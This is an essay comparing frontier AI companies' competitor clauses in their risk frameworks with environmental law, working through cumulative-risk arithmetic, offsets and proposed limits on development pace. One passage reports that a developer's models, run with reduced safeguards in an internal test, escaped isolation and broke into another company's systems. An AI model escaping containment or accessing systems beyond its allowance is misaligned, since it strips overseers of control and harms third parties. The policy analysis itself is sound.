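Company A's change would meet the conditions in OpenAI's framework, because the total risk stayed at 6 per cent and A remained more protective than C. But the change was harmless only while C's safeguards stayed weak. Once C improved, the total was 5 per cent when it could have been 2, and OpenAI's clause does not require a company to restore its safeguards then. Treating the total as the highest of the individual risks also gives companies a reason to wait for each other. If all three models stood at 6 per cent, each company could correctly say that improving its own model would change nothing, and the total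 would stay at 6 until all of them had acted.

Williams and colleagues set out conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company relaxes its safeguards. Attackers must know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily. If half of them have never heard of Model C, the riskiest model, and use the better-known Model A, attackers' average chance of success starts at 3.5 per cent. It rises to 5.5 per cent when Company A relaxes its safeguards, although Model C is no riskier than before.

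Attackers must also gain nothing from using two models together. Suppose an attack has two steps. Model A succeeds at the first step 50 per cent of the time and at the second 2 per cent of the time, and Model B's success rates are the reverse. Either model alone has a 1 per cent chance of completing the attack. An attacker who uses A for the first step and B for the second has a 25 per cent chance, far more than the 2 per cent obtained by adding the two separate risks. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, and cite a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues on attackers who combine individually safe models.

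Accidents are closer to pollution because their number grows with use. Suppose a chatbot with good safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to 2 users in every million each year, and one with weak safeguards to 10. Two companies have 100 million users each. If one has good safeguards and the other weak ones, 1,200 people are harmed each year. If the careful company copies its competitor, 2,000 are harmed, which is 800 more however careless the competitor already was. Strict safeguards might drive some users away, but if a tenth of them moved to the competitor, the total would be only 1,280. The safeguards would prevent no harm only if all the careful company's users moved to the competitor, which is the AI version of perfect substitution.

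The risk that at least one developer loses control of a model also grows with the number of developers. Two models that each carry an independent 1 per cent chance of a disaster carry almost 2 per cent together. Larger risks overlap more, because some disasters can happen only once. If three developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, the total risk is 87.5 per cent, and removing one developer would lower it only to 75 per cent. A marginal test therefore assigns each developer 12.5 percentage points, 37.5 in all, and leaves the other 50 unassigned.

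Developers use similar methods, so their failures may not be independent. If all the models share one hidden flaw, a third developer adds little to the risk, but only because the first two have already made disaster likely.

Some losses of control also happen before a model reaches the public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in an internal security test, escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Having a competitor's riskier model available would not have prevented the escape or the break-in.

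The argument about competitors is therefore strongest for misuse by well-informed attackers who need only one model. Frameworks that deal mainly with catastrophic misuse apply it roughly where it fits best. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI restricts its clause to misuse. OpenAI's covers every risk category its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's covers loss of control over its own systems.

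### The environmental rules and their AI counterparts

Williams and colleagues compare competitor clauses with practice in transport, virus research and asbestos mining. The table's parallels with environmental law are inferred from how the rules work and do not appear in any of the AI documents discussed here.

| Environmental rule | How it fared | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | Agencies judged their own projects, and about 99 per cent avoided a full study | Close: companies judge whether their own models cross a capability threshold |
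| Promised mitigation | Agencies often had no record of whether the measures worked | Close: a company may release a dangerous model because its safeguards are meant to contain it |
| Cumulative review | Often missing or thin, and narrower since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling | Partial: Anthropic analyses the wider industry if it relies on a marginal argument |
| Substitution claim | An American court rejected it for coal mining, and a Dutch court accepted much of it for fuel resale | Close: the clauses on competitors |
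| Ceiling on additions | Bound large plants, but states could restart the count | None in force, though Amodei proposes limits on speed |
| Small-contribution exemption | EPA conceded that one version was flawed, and a court ended the Dutch one | Close: increases in risk that are "small" or not "meaningful" |
| Offset | New plants had to cut more than they added, but auditors found overstated cuts | None, only informal claims to make other developers safer |
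| Divided budget | Worked better for pipes with permits than for farms without them | None |
| Outside party with a right to sue | Forced many of the reforms, often after years of delay | Weak: injured people may sue after the harm |

The environmental rules with close counterparts in AI are mostly those that allow a project to proceed. AI has few counterparts to the rules that limit a total or require someone else to compensate for an addition.

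Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also made its policy mostly procedural. The 2023 version resembled substantive law, because the company had to meet a standard or stop. Apart from its promises to delay, the current version is closer to NEPA. Anthropic has to study the risk, explain its reasoning and get the required approvals, but may then go ahead even if it has reported that the industry-wide risk is high. As with an impact statement, the report may still change the decision by embarrassing or persuading someone.

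Anthropic's checks on its own promises are in some ways better than those behind a mitigated finding. The company must report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described, and a third party reviews its compliance with the main procedures about once a year. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic asks these experts to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

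The competitor clauses set a weak burden of proof. In the Wyoming coal case, judges could examine the Bureau of Land Management's evidence that other mines would fill the gap. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" is demanding, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has done so. Anthropic's reference to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose is circular in the same way as the factory owners' excuse. Anthropic and a competitor could each call the other's risk unavoidable, although both could reduce their own.

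AI marginal risk criteria use words like "small" and "meaningful" without attaching figures to them. EPA's significant impact levels are numerical, so opponents could calculate how many plants below the level would together exceed an increment. Nobody can do the same calculation for several AI companies that each judged their own addition to be small. EPA also accepts that small contributions use up the increment. AI has no equivalent running total, so a small addition is no longer counted once a company has excused it.

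Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes other developers safer works like an offset, so the tests for valid offsets are a useful check on it. A published safety technique would count if another company adopted it, would not have developed something similar anyway, and kept using it for as long as Anthropic's models added risk. Anthropic might meet these tests in some cases. But even emission credits, which had written rules and regulators to check them, often lacked supporting documents when California audited them.

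Environmental groups, First Nations and states could often sue over rules on pollution or land before the worst damage occurred. There are fewer opportunities to do this with AI. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops cancer after being exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some countries would hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies might face similar claims, especially if they recognised a risk and later weakened their safeguards because a competitor had done so. The prospect of damages may make a company more careful, but a court cannot award them until someone has been hurt, and they would mean little after a global catastrophe.

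### The missing total

Two officials who apply an ambient standard to the same readings will reach the same answer, but AI has no common unit for risk. Anthropic (2026) says its risk reports quantify risk "across all our deployed models", which would be a running total for one company. But in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, the main claims about models with harmful goals of their own use words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which cannot be added together across companies.

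Nobody has the job of adding up the marginal risks of separate AI models. The EU Code leaves each signatory to set its own criteria, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Such an authority would do some of the work of an air permit office, but it would also need a limit on combined risk before it could refuse a model that looked harmless by itself.

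AI would be easier to regulate than air and water pollution in one respect, because only a few companies, all of them large, build the most advanced models. They are more like the Chesapeake Bay's sewage works than its farms. Regulators could more easily divide a budget among them and check a shared limit on pace. This advantage shrinks as more developers catch up.

Unlike a factory, which can be closed, an openly downloadable model cannot be recalled once other people have copies. If a dangerous one is released, regulators cannot reduce that part of the risk by tightening rules for the remaining companies. For misuse by informed attackers, this supports the developers' argument that stricter safeguards elsewhere may achieve little. The first such release is also much more serious than a marginal test at the time would suggest, because every later company can use it as a baseline.

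### Proposals for shared limits

Developers have begun to ask for rules that would bind their competitors too. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He rejects a full stop to development as infeasible and undesirable.

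Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A developer with four new models a year would wait a total of 56 days under Anthropic's rule and 240 to 360 days under the law. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes the company's move as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

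OpenAI also supports controlling the pace, through collective action by developers and government measures that change their incentives, and has promised specific proposals. The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

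Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. The air permit rules give this suspicion some support, since the first company to get a permit under a tight ceiling may welcome the ceiling for shutting out the next. But a limit that serves a leading company's commercial interest can also be good for everyone else. The objection is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the limit and to hear from the companies it would hold back.

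A speed limit would also be a partial ceiling, like the yearly cap on land disturbance in the Blueberry River agreement. A waiting period between models would give evaluators and safety researchers more time, but the combined risk could keep rising, more slowly, unless their work reduced it at least as fast as new models added to it.
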